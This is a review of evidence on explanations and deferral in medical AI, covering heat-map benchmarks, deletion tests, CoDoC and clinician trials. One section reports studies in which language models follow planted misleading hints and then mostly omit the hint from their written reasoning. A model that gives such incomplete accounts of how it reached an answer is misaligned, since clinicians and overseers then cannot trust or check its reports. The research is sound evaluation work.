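Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested whether heat maps from seven methods fall where radiologists see disease. They compared the heat maps for ten findings with outlines that radiologists had drawn on 668 test X-rays from 500 patients. A separate group of radiologists marked the same images to provide a human comparison. Grad-CAM did best overall, but all seven methods located disease less accurately than the radiologists, especially when the abnormality was small or had a complicated shape.

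Chapagai and colleagues ran the same benchmark on a convolutional network and a transformer, a newer type of network that divides the image into patches. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. Results varied widely by finding. Enlarged hearts take up a large area in the middle of the image, and at one hospital the convolutional network's hottest point was inside the outline for 96% of them. In another set of images, it was inside the outline for only 5% of cases of pleural thickening (scarring of the lining around the lung).

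A heat map that misses the outline may misdescribe the model, or the model may have used something outside the outline. Researchers try to tell these apart with deletion tests, in which they hide the parts of the image that the map ranks highest and record how fast the model's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, applied such tests to a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. Blacking out patches in the order given by Grad-CAM produced an average confidence of 0.347 during the test, hardly lower than the 0.355 from blacking them out at random. When they instead stopped the network from using the patches at all, the average was 0.336 in Grad-CAM's order and 0.512 in random order. This is probably because black squares don't resemble anything in a real scan and disrupt the network's predictions wherever they appear. The way of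 hiding patches also changed which explanation method ranked first. A claim that a heat map is faithful therefore means little without details of the test. However, this model was right on only 57% of test scans, and a stronger one might give a different ranking.

Vision-language models answer questions about images, and developers often present their "attention", the weight they give to each part of the image, as an explanation. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) covered small patches of chest X-rays one at a time and recorded how much the answer shifted. In three versions of MedGemma, Google's open medical model, the rank correlation between a patch's attention and the shift from covering it was between −0.05 and −0.17, so patches with more attention tended to affect the answer slightly less. On a second set of X-rays, the correlation was about +0.06. Another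 model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99% of the time, so its answers hardly depended on the image.

These results are good evidence against reading attention as an explanation, but weaker evidence on whether ordinary heat maps are better. The best attention map put 21% of its total weight inside the radiologists' outlines, and so did the Grad-CAM map of a conventional classifier that Sadanandan and Behzadan used for comparison.

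### Whether a heat map can expose a wrong answer

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether heat maps contain the information a doctor would need to notice a wrong prediction. They trained their two networks on X-rays from one US hospital and evaluated them on images from the same hospital, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi, with about 304,000 decisions per network. The test included many errors, since between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false positives.

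For each reported finding, the researchers measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest, compared with a map spread evenly over the image. They then paired correct findings with wrong ones. At the training hospital, the correct finding had the more concentrated map in 48% of pairs for the convolutional network and 52% for the transformer, close to the 50% expected by chance. The model's confidence was higher for the correct finding in 65% and 66% of pairs, respectively. In Hanoi, the convolutional network's maps did better, with the correct finding's map more concentrated in 62% of pairs, but its confidence was higher for the correct finding in 69%.

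Adding the map to an error detector based on confidence never improved this figure by more than about 1 percentage point, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector about 2 points worse. At the training hospital, findings with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the detector learned to rate them as more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, such findings were wrong less often. Keeping only the more confident half of this network's findings in Hanoi would have cut the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps would have cut it to 50%.

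Part of the reason is how Grad-CAM works. In networks of this type, the values on the map before step 4 add up to the diagnosis score, apart from a constant and a change of scale. The map therefore shows how the score is spread over the image and is not an independent check on it. When the network confidently reports disease that isn't there, some region, usually inside the chest, has contributed strongly to the score, just as when the network is right.

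The measure is crude, however, because it records only whether the colour falls on the chest. A radiologist would look for much more and might reject a map centred on the wrong lobe of the lung. No radiologists took part, so the study can't rule this out. Both networks' maps had also passed Adebayo's randomisation test. That test can exclude maps that don't depend on what the model learned, but a map that passes may still not help anyone spot errors.

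### Two faults that developers found by looking inside

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate model. A model made of readable rules, trained on the same data, included a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. If hospitals had used the model to send these patients home, the patients would have lost that treatment. The team decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

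The 2015 paper revisited the problem with a model that adds up a separate, readable curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. The model was about as accurate as the opaque models it was compared with. It also contained the asthma effect, which developers could remove by editing one term.

In this case, a readable model exposed a fault in the data, and people with medical knowledge recognised it. The neural network itself was never explained. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the patients with asthma there had also received intensive care and survived. A developer who finds such a fault can correct it once for everyone. A SHAP chart at the bedside might have shown asthma lowering one patient's predicted risk, but that would protect patients only if every doctor noticed it every time.

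*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined models trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The training images with COVID-19 came from different collections than those without it, so any difference between the collections could help predict the diagnosis. On new images from the same collections, the models ranked an image with COVID-19 above one without it more than 99% of the time. On images from other hospitals, this fell to between 70% and 80%. Heat maps highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that technicians place on X-rays to mark left and right. The researchers then edited images to confirm that such features affected the prediction.

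In this case, the fall in accuracy at other hospitals showed that something was wrong, and the heat maps helped the researchers find out what. They could compare many maps, use a second technique and rerun the model on altered images, whereas a doctor with one patient sees only one map. If it highlights a marker in the corner, she may well become suspicious, but she can't tell from the map whether the model would have given the same answer without the marker.

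### Written reasons from language models

To test whether a language model's written reasons produced its answer, researchers change the question or the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

One test is to delete the evidence that a model cites and see whether its answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions from MedQA, a collection modelled on US medical licensing exams. Each step of the model's reasoning quoted a phrase from the question. When the researchers blanked out that phrase, the answer changed for only about 10% of steps. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models with 150 questions and found that removing a cited concept changed the answer 23% of the time. The answer changed less often when it was originally correct (21%) than when it was wrong (40%), which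 they see as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

A reason can fail the deletion test even if it contributed to the answer, because the remaining reasons may be enough to support the same answer. For example, if a patient has crushing chest pain, a heart tracing typical of a heart attack and a raised blood marker of heart damage, a good doctor would still diagnose a heart attack without any one of these facts. Correct answers probably come more often from questions with several clues pointing the same way, so they should score worse on this test. The low percentages therefore overstate how much of the reasoning is irrelevant.

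*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of this problem by editing a clinical detail and checking whether the new reasoning mentioned it. For example, the researchers changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about chronic mountain sickness, and one model still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across the open models whose reasoning they could record, 73% of edits to age, sex, severity or the presence of a symptom changed neither the written reasoning nor the answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them, so keeping the answer was usually reasonable. It is more worrying that the reasoning did not mention the change, although a model could have taken it into account without writing about it.

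Xu and colleagues also edited the model's reasoning by cutting it short, deleting steps or swapping key words, then let the model continue to an answer. In the typical model, accuracy hardly changed. They call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. They note that this is a weaker claim than "unfaithful", because the text might still correctly describe how the model reached its answer. Most of the models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) extends the approach to models that read medical images. It changes the side of the body, the severity or the diagnosis in the model's own reasoning and checks whether the answer changes to match.

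Planting a misleading hint gives the clearest evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, because researchers know what changed the answer. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line naming a wrong option as the correct one, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of cases.

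*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) reports a larger test with a newer model, GPT-5.4, and two open models. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time when the question included invented evidence for it, and 49% of the time when the question included only an assertion that it was correct. On a subset of the questions, 87% of GPT-5.4's visible answers did not mention the assertion. Of those answers, 61% had adopted the wrong option. The two open models print their full reasoning along with a final answer, and the reasoning mentioned the misleading text in 81% to 98% of cases.

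Clinicians usually see only the final answer because the companies behind the leading models withhold the full reasoning, which can make errors harder to detect. A second language model, told what to look for, caught 78% of corrupted answers when it read an open model's full reasoning, but at most 32% when it read only the final answer. In both cases, it wrongly flagged 5% of sound answers. Such misleading text can also arise without an attacker, as in Linzmayer and Elhadad's example of a wrong diagnosis that staff copy from note to note until it looks like established history.

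The factual accuracy of a rationale is a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is right. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had dermatologists rate the reasoning of several small open models on photographs of skin disease. The two best models often scored near the maximum for factual accuracy whether or not their diagnosis was correct. Ratings for specificity, which depended on picking out the visual features that distinguish one disease from another, separated right from wrong diagnoses much better. On hospital cases, MedGemma scored above 4 for specificity when it was right and just over 1 when it was wrong. But the dermatologists also judged whether the diagnosis was correct, which may have influenced their ratings, and a clinician who didn't know might find the difference less obvious.

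### The argument over whether explanations are necessary

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. In her view, a post hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always agreed with the original model could replace it. She also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure.

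The pneumonia project supports her on both points, since the readable model was about as accurate as the other models and let developers find and remove the asthma effect. It also shows that a readable model can be dangerous until someone with medical knowledge reads it. For images, the results above support only the first half of her case. They show that heat maps often describe the network poorly, but not that a simple model could read X-rays as accurately.

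By contrast, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current post hoc explanations can't justify a decision about an individual patient. They warn that doctors tend to assume the model found in a marked region whatever they would have looked for there themselves. They would rely on thorough validation instead, though they accept that explanations can help developers find faults. The COVID-19 case closely fits this position, as do the tests by Chapagai and colleagues, in which the maps for wrong findings were usually as plausible as those for correct ones.

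Others think validation is not enough. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers and found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable. Opponents of a requirement often compare opaque models to drugs such as lithium, which doctors prescribe because trials show they work, though nobody fully understands how. Defenders of explanation reply that a drug's effect usually carries over from a trial to other hospitals, while a model that works at one hospital may fail at another. They cite a model that outperformed specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease during its development but could not grade many photographs taken in poor light at a hospital in Thailand.

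Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network detected 42% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the training hospital but less than 1% at Stanford with the same threshold. It still ranked most Stanford images with oedema above those without. The defenders are therefore right that validation at one hospital is weak evidence of performance at another. But the heat maps did not reveal the network's errors at Stanford either, and resetting the threshold on a sample of local cases would have addressed the problem more directly. Blackman and Veerapen similarly argue that doctors can use information about how developers built and tested a model to judge whether it will generalise, and that a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer.

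Defenders also reply that good medicine requires doctors to judge whether general evidence applies to the patient in front of them. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data without any explanation of the output. She can do this only if the developer publishes a description of those people, and only for the characteristics that the developer recorded.

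Written reasons could help here even when they do not drive the model's answer, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because they give the doctor an argument for the diagnosis that she can check. But the experiments with hints show that this argument can leave out what determined the answer.

Defenders also say that an accurate model does not guarantee better care, because the result depends on how people respond to its advice. Only experiments with clinicians can show whether explanations improve that response.

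Blackman and Veerapen object that many arguments for explanation assume that the model decides alone. They find the case against opaque models persuasive in that situation, but much weaker when a clinician decides, using the model as one source of advice. On this view, the case for explanation is strongest when software such as ChestLink clears an X-ray on its own. Nobody is present to read an explanation at that point, so it would have to serve the people who build the software and audit its decisions afterwards.

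## Deferral tested on past cases and with clinicians

Much of the evidence on deferral comes from simulations on past cases. Google and DeepMind tested their deferral system, CoDoC, this way on breast cancer and tuberculosis.

### How CoDoC chooses which cases to defer

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) introduced CoDoC, an add-on to an existing diagnostic model. CoDoC does not process images. To set it up, a hospital supplies three facts about each past case: the model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's recorded opinion, and whether the patient had the disease, as established by a biopsy, for example. A few hundred cases are typically enough, according to DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*.

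Mozannar and Sontag's method trains the classifier and the deferral option together, so it requires access to the model's inner workings. Hospitals rarely have that access to commercial products, and regulators may require the products to stay unchanged. CoDoC gives up the possible benefits of joint training so that it can work with such products.

CoDoC uses the past cases to estimate the scores at which patients would do better with the clinician's answer. Suppose the model reports disease when the score is above 0.5. It would clear an image that scores 0.4, so deferring that image changes the result only if the clinician would report disease. Deferral then either catches disease that the model would have missed or, if the patient is healthy, causes a false alarm.

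Suppose that 2% of all diseased patients and 1% of all healthy ones have both a model score near 0.4 and a clinician's report of disease. Deferring scores near 0.4 to the clinician raises sensitivity by 2 percentage points and lowers specificity by 1. If the hospital gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, CoDoC defers these cases. For scores near 0.1, the percentages might be 0.1% and 3%, so CoDoC would leave those images to the model.

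For a score *z* below the model's threshold, the advantage of deferring to the clinician is λ*a*(*z*) − (1 − λ)*b*(*z*), where λ is the weight on sensitivity. The term *a*(*z*) is the share of diseased patients who have that score and whom the clinician reports as diseased, and *b*(*z*) is the corresponding share of healthy patients. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive. Above the threshold, deferral changes the result only if the clinician would clear a patient whom the model flags, so the comparison is reversed.

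These estimates are noisy, because few past patients have both the disease and any particular score. An older approach tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that would have worked best on the past cases. But if no past case scored between 0.31 and 0.38, every threshold in that gap gives the same result, so you can't tell from the past cases which will work best on new patients. CoDoC counts each past case a little towards nearby scores, which smooths the estimates and gives a definite boundary. The two approaches gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a US dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

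### CoDoC's results

The main test used mammograms (breast X-rays) from 25,856 women at two screening centres in England. Biopsies confirmed breast cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. Two US tests used mammograms from other screening services. The tuberculosis test used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, half to set up CoDoC and half to test it. Each table cell gives sensitivity and then specificity, as the 2022 preprint reports them.

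| | Clinicians alone | Model alone | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, deferring to two readers | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| UK, deferring to one reader | 62.7%, 92.8% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 64.4%, 96.5% |
| US, same model in a new population | 50.0%, 88.0% | 48.3%, 86.3% | 50.0%, 91.2% |
| US, another developer's model | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 3 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |

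In the UK, two radiologists read each mammogram and sometimes a third settles the result. Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than this practice at the same rate of missed cancers, with 66% less work for clinicians. The specificities in the table imply a slightly smaller improvement, from 39 to 31 false positives per 1,000 healthy women, or about a fifth. Readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7, so CoDoC must have settled about two-thirds of the cases without a radiologist. The UK sensitivities look low because the study also counted cancers found up to 39 months later, some of which were probably not visible on the original image.

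A hospital could also set CoDoC to find more cancers. Sensitivity was then 71.0% and specificity 95.1%. Among the 25,856 women, that means about 14 more cancers found and about 250 more false alarms than with double reading. Under the paper's statistical test, this specificity is no worse than before, because the test allows a loss of up to 5 percentage points. That margin is generous for screening, where nearly everyone is healthy.

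The paper also describes deferral to a single reader as more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload. The table does not fully support the accuracy claim. Deferral had slightly higher specificity (96.5% compared with 96.1%) but lower sensitivity (64.4% compared with 67.6%), missing about 13 more cancers. A screening programme short of radiologists might still accept the lower sensitivity.

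The US tests are an encouraging sign that CoDoC can work in new settings. The model from the UK test did worse in a US population that it had not been trained on, but CoDoC, set up again on local cases, still did better than the model or the reader alone, even with only 40 local cases to learn from. The most impressive-looking result in the table, with another developer's model, comes from a test set with only about 30 cancers, so a sensitivity of 96.7% means finding 29 of them.

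Deferral also raised sensitivity, specificity or both for each individual UK reader whose opinions CoDoC had not learned from. For women over 70, the model raised many more false alarms than the reader did. CoDoC had no information about age, but it deferred more of these women because their scores more often fell in the range it defers. It recovered much of the lost specificity but did not do better than the reader.

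In Dhaka, X-rays are used to decide who gets Xpert, a genetic test of sputum for tuberculosis. Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC on this task with five commercial models, all of which were more accurate than the radiologists. CoDoC still improved three of them, cutting false positives by 5% to 15%, and required one radiologist reading for every three or four people. This agrees with the theory that deferral can help even when the clinician is worse overall, as long as the clinician is better on the deferred cases.

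CoDoC brought no significant gain with the two most accurate models. To test whether the method was at fault, the researchers let it choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer and, unrealistically, fitted it to the test cases. It still hardly improved on the model alone. Any system that defers based on the score alone would therefore have gained little too, because the radiologists were not clearly better than the model in any range of scores. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it adopts deferral.

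All of these tests were retrospective, so no patient's care depended on CoDoC. DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical and the work as theoretical. It released the code and said it was evaluating the system with outside partners.

### Decision referral in German breast screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the older approach, which uses two fixed thresholds. The software reports a mammogram as normal if the model's score is below the lower threshold, and a "safety net" warns of cancer if the score is above the upper one. Radiologists decide the cases in between without seeing the model's output, because the researchers feared it might mislead them.

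The study used about 1.2 million examinations from eight German screening sites. The figures below come from two sites whose data were not used to train the model. They cover 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations, weighted to match their proportions in real screening. The last three rows use different values for the two thresholds.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly cleared by software |
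|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, clearing more | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, clearing fewer and warning more | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, but in the main setting, combining the two gave higher sensitivity and specificity than either achieved alone. When tested on women who were not in the training data but came from the same six sites, sensitivity rose from 85.7% to 89.7% and specificity from 93.4% to 93.8%, and the software correctly cleared 60.7% of examinations.

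These sensitivities can't be compared with CoDoC's. Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers that screening had detected, so double reading has 100% sensitivity by definition. Cancers that both readers missed are not in the data, so the software's measured sensitivity doesn't depend on whether it would find them. The study therefore shows that the software can catch cancers that one of two readers missed, but not whether women would have fewer cancers diagnosed between screening rounds.

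The gain in sensitivity also depends entirely on the safety net, because clearing an examination never finds a cancer and the simulation uses the radiologist's recorded decisions on referred cases. In practice, the warning would appear only after a radiologist had judged the examination normal or benign, and the simulation assumes that she always changes her mind. If she dismissed some correct warnings, the gain would shrink, and if she dismissed false ones, specificity would be higher than the table shows. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports PRAIM, a later study of AI in routine use, which another section covers.

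Both developers had an interest in good results. Google funded the CoDoC study, and Vara, a Berlin company that employed several of the authors, funded the German one.

### Deferral on degraded images

In their glaucoma study, Wundram and Baumgartner also used degraded photographs to test their two networks trained with a "defer" output and five ways of estimating uncertainty. They added five levels of blur and five of random noise to simulate the poorer images a model may be given in use.

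Blur made little difference to most methods, but noise did more harm. With noise, accuracy on the images that one trained network kept fell at every deferral rate, which means it was deferring images it would have classified correctly. The other trained network's deferral rate became hard to control, because lowering the training penalty that developers use to set it sometimes made the network defer fewer images instead of more.

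Only two methods still worked properly on noisy images, and both estimate uncertainty by varying the network's weights. SWAG, the better of the two, records the weights at several points late in training, fits a bell curve to them, and draws ten slightly different networks from it. If the ten disagree about an image, the system defers it to a clinician. The other method, a Bayesian neural network, learns a range for each weight instead of a single value. Its uncertainty estimates were so small that a hospital would have to adjust the deferral threshold in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

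Uncertainty estimates also have a practical advantage because a hospital can change the deferral threshold at any time, whereas the researchers had to train ten versions of each "defer" network to get different deferral rates. But they tested only two such networks on one dataset, and added noise only roughly imitates data from a new clinic. No clinicians took part. The study scored each method by its accuracy on the images it did not defer, so a method could score well by deferring images that an eye specialist would also get wrong.

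### Deferral with written guidance

CoDoC and the German system give the clinician no advice on the cases they defer. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) argues that this leaves clinicians to make the hardest decisions without help, and presents a language model that adds a short note to these cases. The model reads written reports of MRI scans of the lower back and decides whether each one describes a narrowing of the spinal canal or of the spaces around the nerves. Its note gives a probability, the best reason to think the narrowing is present and the best reason to think it isn't.

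The system computes a second probability by running a small classifier on the language model's internal activity. This second probability was better for choosing which cases to defer, and averaging the two probabilities gave the most accurate classifications. The researchers trained a fairly small open model on answers from a larger one, so that a hospital could run it on its own computers without sending records to an outside company.

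The pilot study used the 30 cases, out of 540, on which the model was least certain. Twenty biomedical researchers who were not specialists in spinal disorders answered each one. Answers that matched the model's stood, but participants who disagreed with the model saw the note and could change their answer or keep it. All 20 became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model. They weren't simply giving in to the model, since they were more likely to switch when it was right than when it was wrong.

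The result is promising, but the study can't show that the written reasons produced it. Participants who saw a note also learned that the model disagreed with them, which may have been enough to make them look again. A comparison group that learned of the disagreement but saw no reasons would have separated the two effects. The study also had participants commit to an answer before they saw the note. In the proposed system, the note arrives with the case, and a clinician who reads it first may never form an independent opinion. Spine specialists might gain less from notes on reports they can already interpret well.

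### What people do with a deferred case

The CoDoC and German simulations assume that a clinician judges a deferred case exactly as she did without AI, and both papers acknowledge this. In real use, she might know that the case was difficult for the software, and she would see a different mix of cases. She might take more care, lose confidence or order more tests.

In the UK simulation with two readers, CoDoC deferred about a third of all cases and spared about 8 in every 1,000 healthy women a false alarm. A small change in the readers' behaviour would erase this improvement in specificity, if knowing about the deferral led them to recall another 24 of every 1,000 healthy women in the deferred third.

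Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the assumption outside medicine. They asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs, all of which a model had deferred. Participants saw no message with 20 of the photographs. With the other 60, they saw that the model had deferred, its prediction, or both. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model's predictions were right for exactly half.

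| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% right | About 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% right | About 59% |

The two approximate figures follow from the averages in the paper. Telling people that the model had deferred made them more accurate, and showing them its prediction made them less accurate. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder once they knew an image was difficult, but the study did not record how long participants took. Because the deferral message changed people's accuracy, a simulation based on their unaided answers would have given the wrong figure.

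The harm from showing predictions came from the images that the model got wrong. When people saw only the prediction, their accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points on these images and rose by 5.1 points on the images that the model got right. People who saw no prediction were right on 66.3% of the images that the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, so when a person and the model disagreed, the model was right only about 40% of the time. As the formula in the first section shows, following a model more often reduces accuracy when the model is right in fewer than half of the disagreements. Participants moved most towards the model's answer when they were least sure of their own.

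The same problem could arise in medicine, because a good deferral rule selects the cases on which the model's advice is worst. If a system defers only where the clinician is more accurate on a yes-or-no diagnosis, the model must be wrong in most of the deferred cases where the two disagree. Showing the clinician the model's prediction can then help only if she can tell when it is right. Participants in the guided deferral pilot apparently could tell, perhaps because they had answered first and had reasons to examine. That system also deferred based only on the model's uncertainty, so people were not necessarily more accurate than the model on the deferred cases.

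The Serengeti results may not carry over to doctors. The participants were not experts and their accuracy was close to guessing. Half the photographs contained an animal, while a far smaller share of mammograms show cancer. Two specialists who worked with the photographs also did better when they knew about the deferral, but the two messages together had a slightly different effect on them. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact pattern would hold for other data or other levels of expertise. The experiment is better evidence that the message matters than that any particular message is best for radiologists.

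Another approach is to withhold predictions that are likely to be poor, while the clinician still sees every case. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) use a second model to audit the first and suppress such predictions. They report that this can improve the joint performance of people and AI. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) also lists selective withholding among the ways to reduce automation bias. However, a clinician used to seeing warnings might take a missing prediction to mean that nothing is wrong, and miss a disease she would have found without AI.

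A hospital could instead show every prediction and warn staff that the model makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that such warnings reduce how much people adopt an AI's bias. But a general warning applies equally to correct and incorrect predictions, so it may also lead people to reject correct ones. A deferral message identifies the cases that need more care, but only if the model's uncertainty reliably indicates error.

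## Experiments on explanations in diagnosis

Researchers can test whether explanations help a doctor by showing her the same predictions, some of them known to be wrong, with and without explanations. Useful explanations should lead her to reject more of the wrong predictions without rejecting more of the right ones.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply the blood with enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide from it. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways)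 or some combination. Six of the descriptions came with a model's predictions. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-ray.

The predictions came from a sound model for three of the six patients and from models the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the 73.0% that clinicians achieved without AI.

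| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models reduced clinicians' accuracy much more than the sound model increased it. With heat maps, the loss was about 2 points smaller, but chance could easily explain that difference (95% confidence interval, 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Heat maps may still help somewhat against biased predictions, but the trial shows that they are not enough, because even an improvement of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than with no AI. If these gains and losses carried over to practice, a model with heat maps would improve accuracy only when its predictions were sound for more than about two-thirds of patients.

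In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour calls for better tools to show clinicians why a model makes a decision. A better display may not help if the heat map contains little information about the model's errors, as Chapagai and colleagues found for the maps they tested. Clinicians must also know what a suspicious map looks like. A model that relies on age might respond to thin bones on the X-ray, but few people who saw colour over the ribs would conclude that the model had diagnosed pneumonia because the patient was old.

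### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

An ordinary heat map leaves the doctor to guess what the model found in the coloured area. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a model designed to remove this guesswork. The model looks for features that dermatologists already use to tell melanoma from ordinary moles (nevi), such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and reports melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. The screen names the features and outlines where the model found them.

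To train the model, 14 dermatologists marked such features on 3,611 images. The model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network. This somewhat supports Rudin's view that readable models need not be less accurate, even for images. However, only the last step is readable, because a neural network still decides whether each feature is present.

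The study had three rounds. Clinicians diagnosed images without the model in the first, with its predictions in the second, and with both predictions and explanations in the third. The comparison of the first two rounds included 109 of the 116 participants.

| | Alone | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
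| Agreement when the model was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Adding explanations raised clinicians' trust in the model's decisions by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.34), and almost all the improvement in accuracy came from the model's predictions rather than the explanations.

The agreement figures may explain why more trust made so little difference. If the model was right on 81% of the images in the study, as it was on the full test set, explanations raised agreement by about 2 points when it was right and about 5 points when it was wrong. Because right predictions were much more common, the gains on them would have slightly outweighed the losses on wrong ones. The increase in agreement with wrong predictions could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9 points), so the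 study raises concern about over-reliance but does not prove it.

Clinicians' trust also did not vary with the model's confidence. In the last round, the screen showed that confidence, yet the average trust rating was 6.95 out of 10 when it was high and 6.96 when it was low. Ratings depended much more on whether clinicians agreed with the model's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they didn't. Trust based on agreement gives doctors little protection when they and the model make the same mistake, because their trust will be high then too.

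The explanations may not account for all of the increase in trust, because the last round also introduced the model's confidence, which the second round did not show. The explanations combined words with outlined regions, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two.

Clinicians with a good knowledge of dermoscopy (the examination of skin through a special magnifier) gained slightly more from explanations. Accuracy fell most with explanations in the group that rarely used dermoscopy. A list of technical features is probably most useful to clinicians who can check the skin for them.

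### A gain in accuracy, with the order fixed

The same research group later found a clearer benefit in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with AI predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations added (p = 0.013), an average gain of about half a correct diagnosis per 16 images. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

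The researchers suggest several reasons why this study found a gain when the earlier one did not. The new model was more accurate, and it showed only the explanation with the highest confidence, whereas the earlier one showed them all. The dermatologists also had only one task, because the study did not ask them to rate their trust or confidence. These reasons are plausible, but the two results are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

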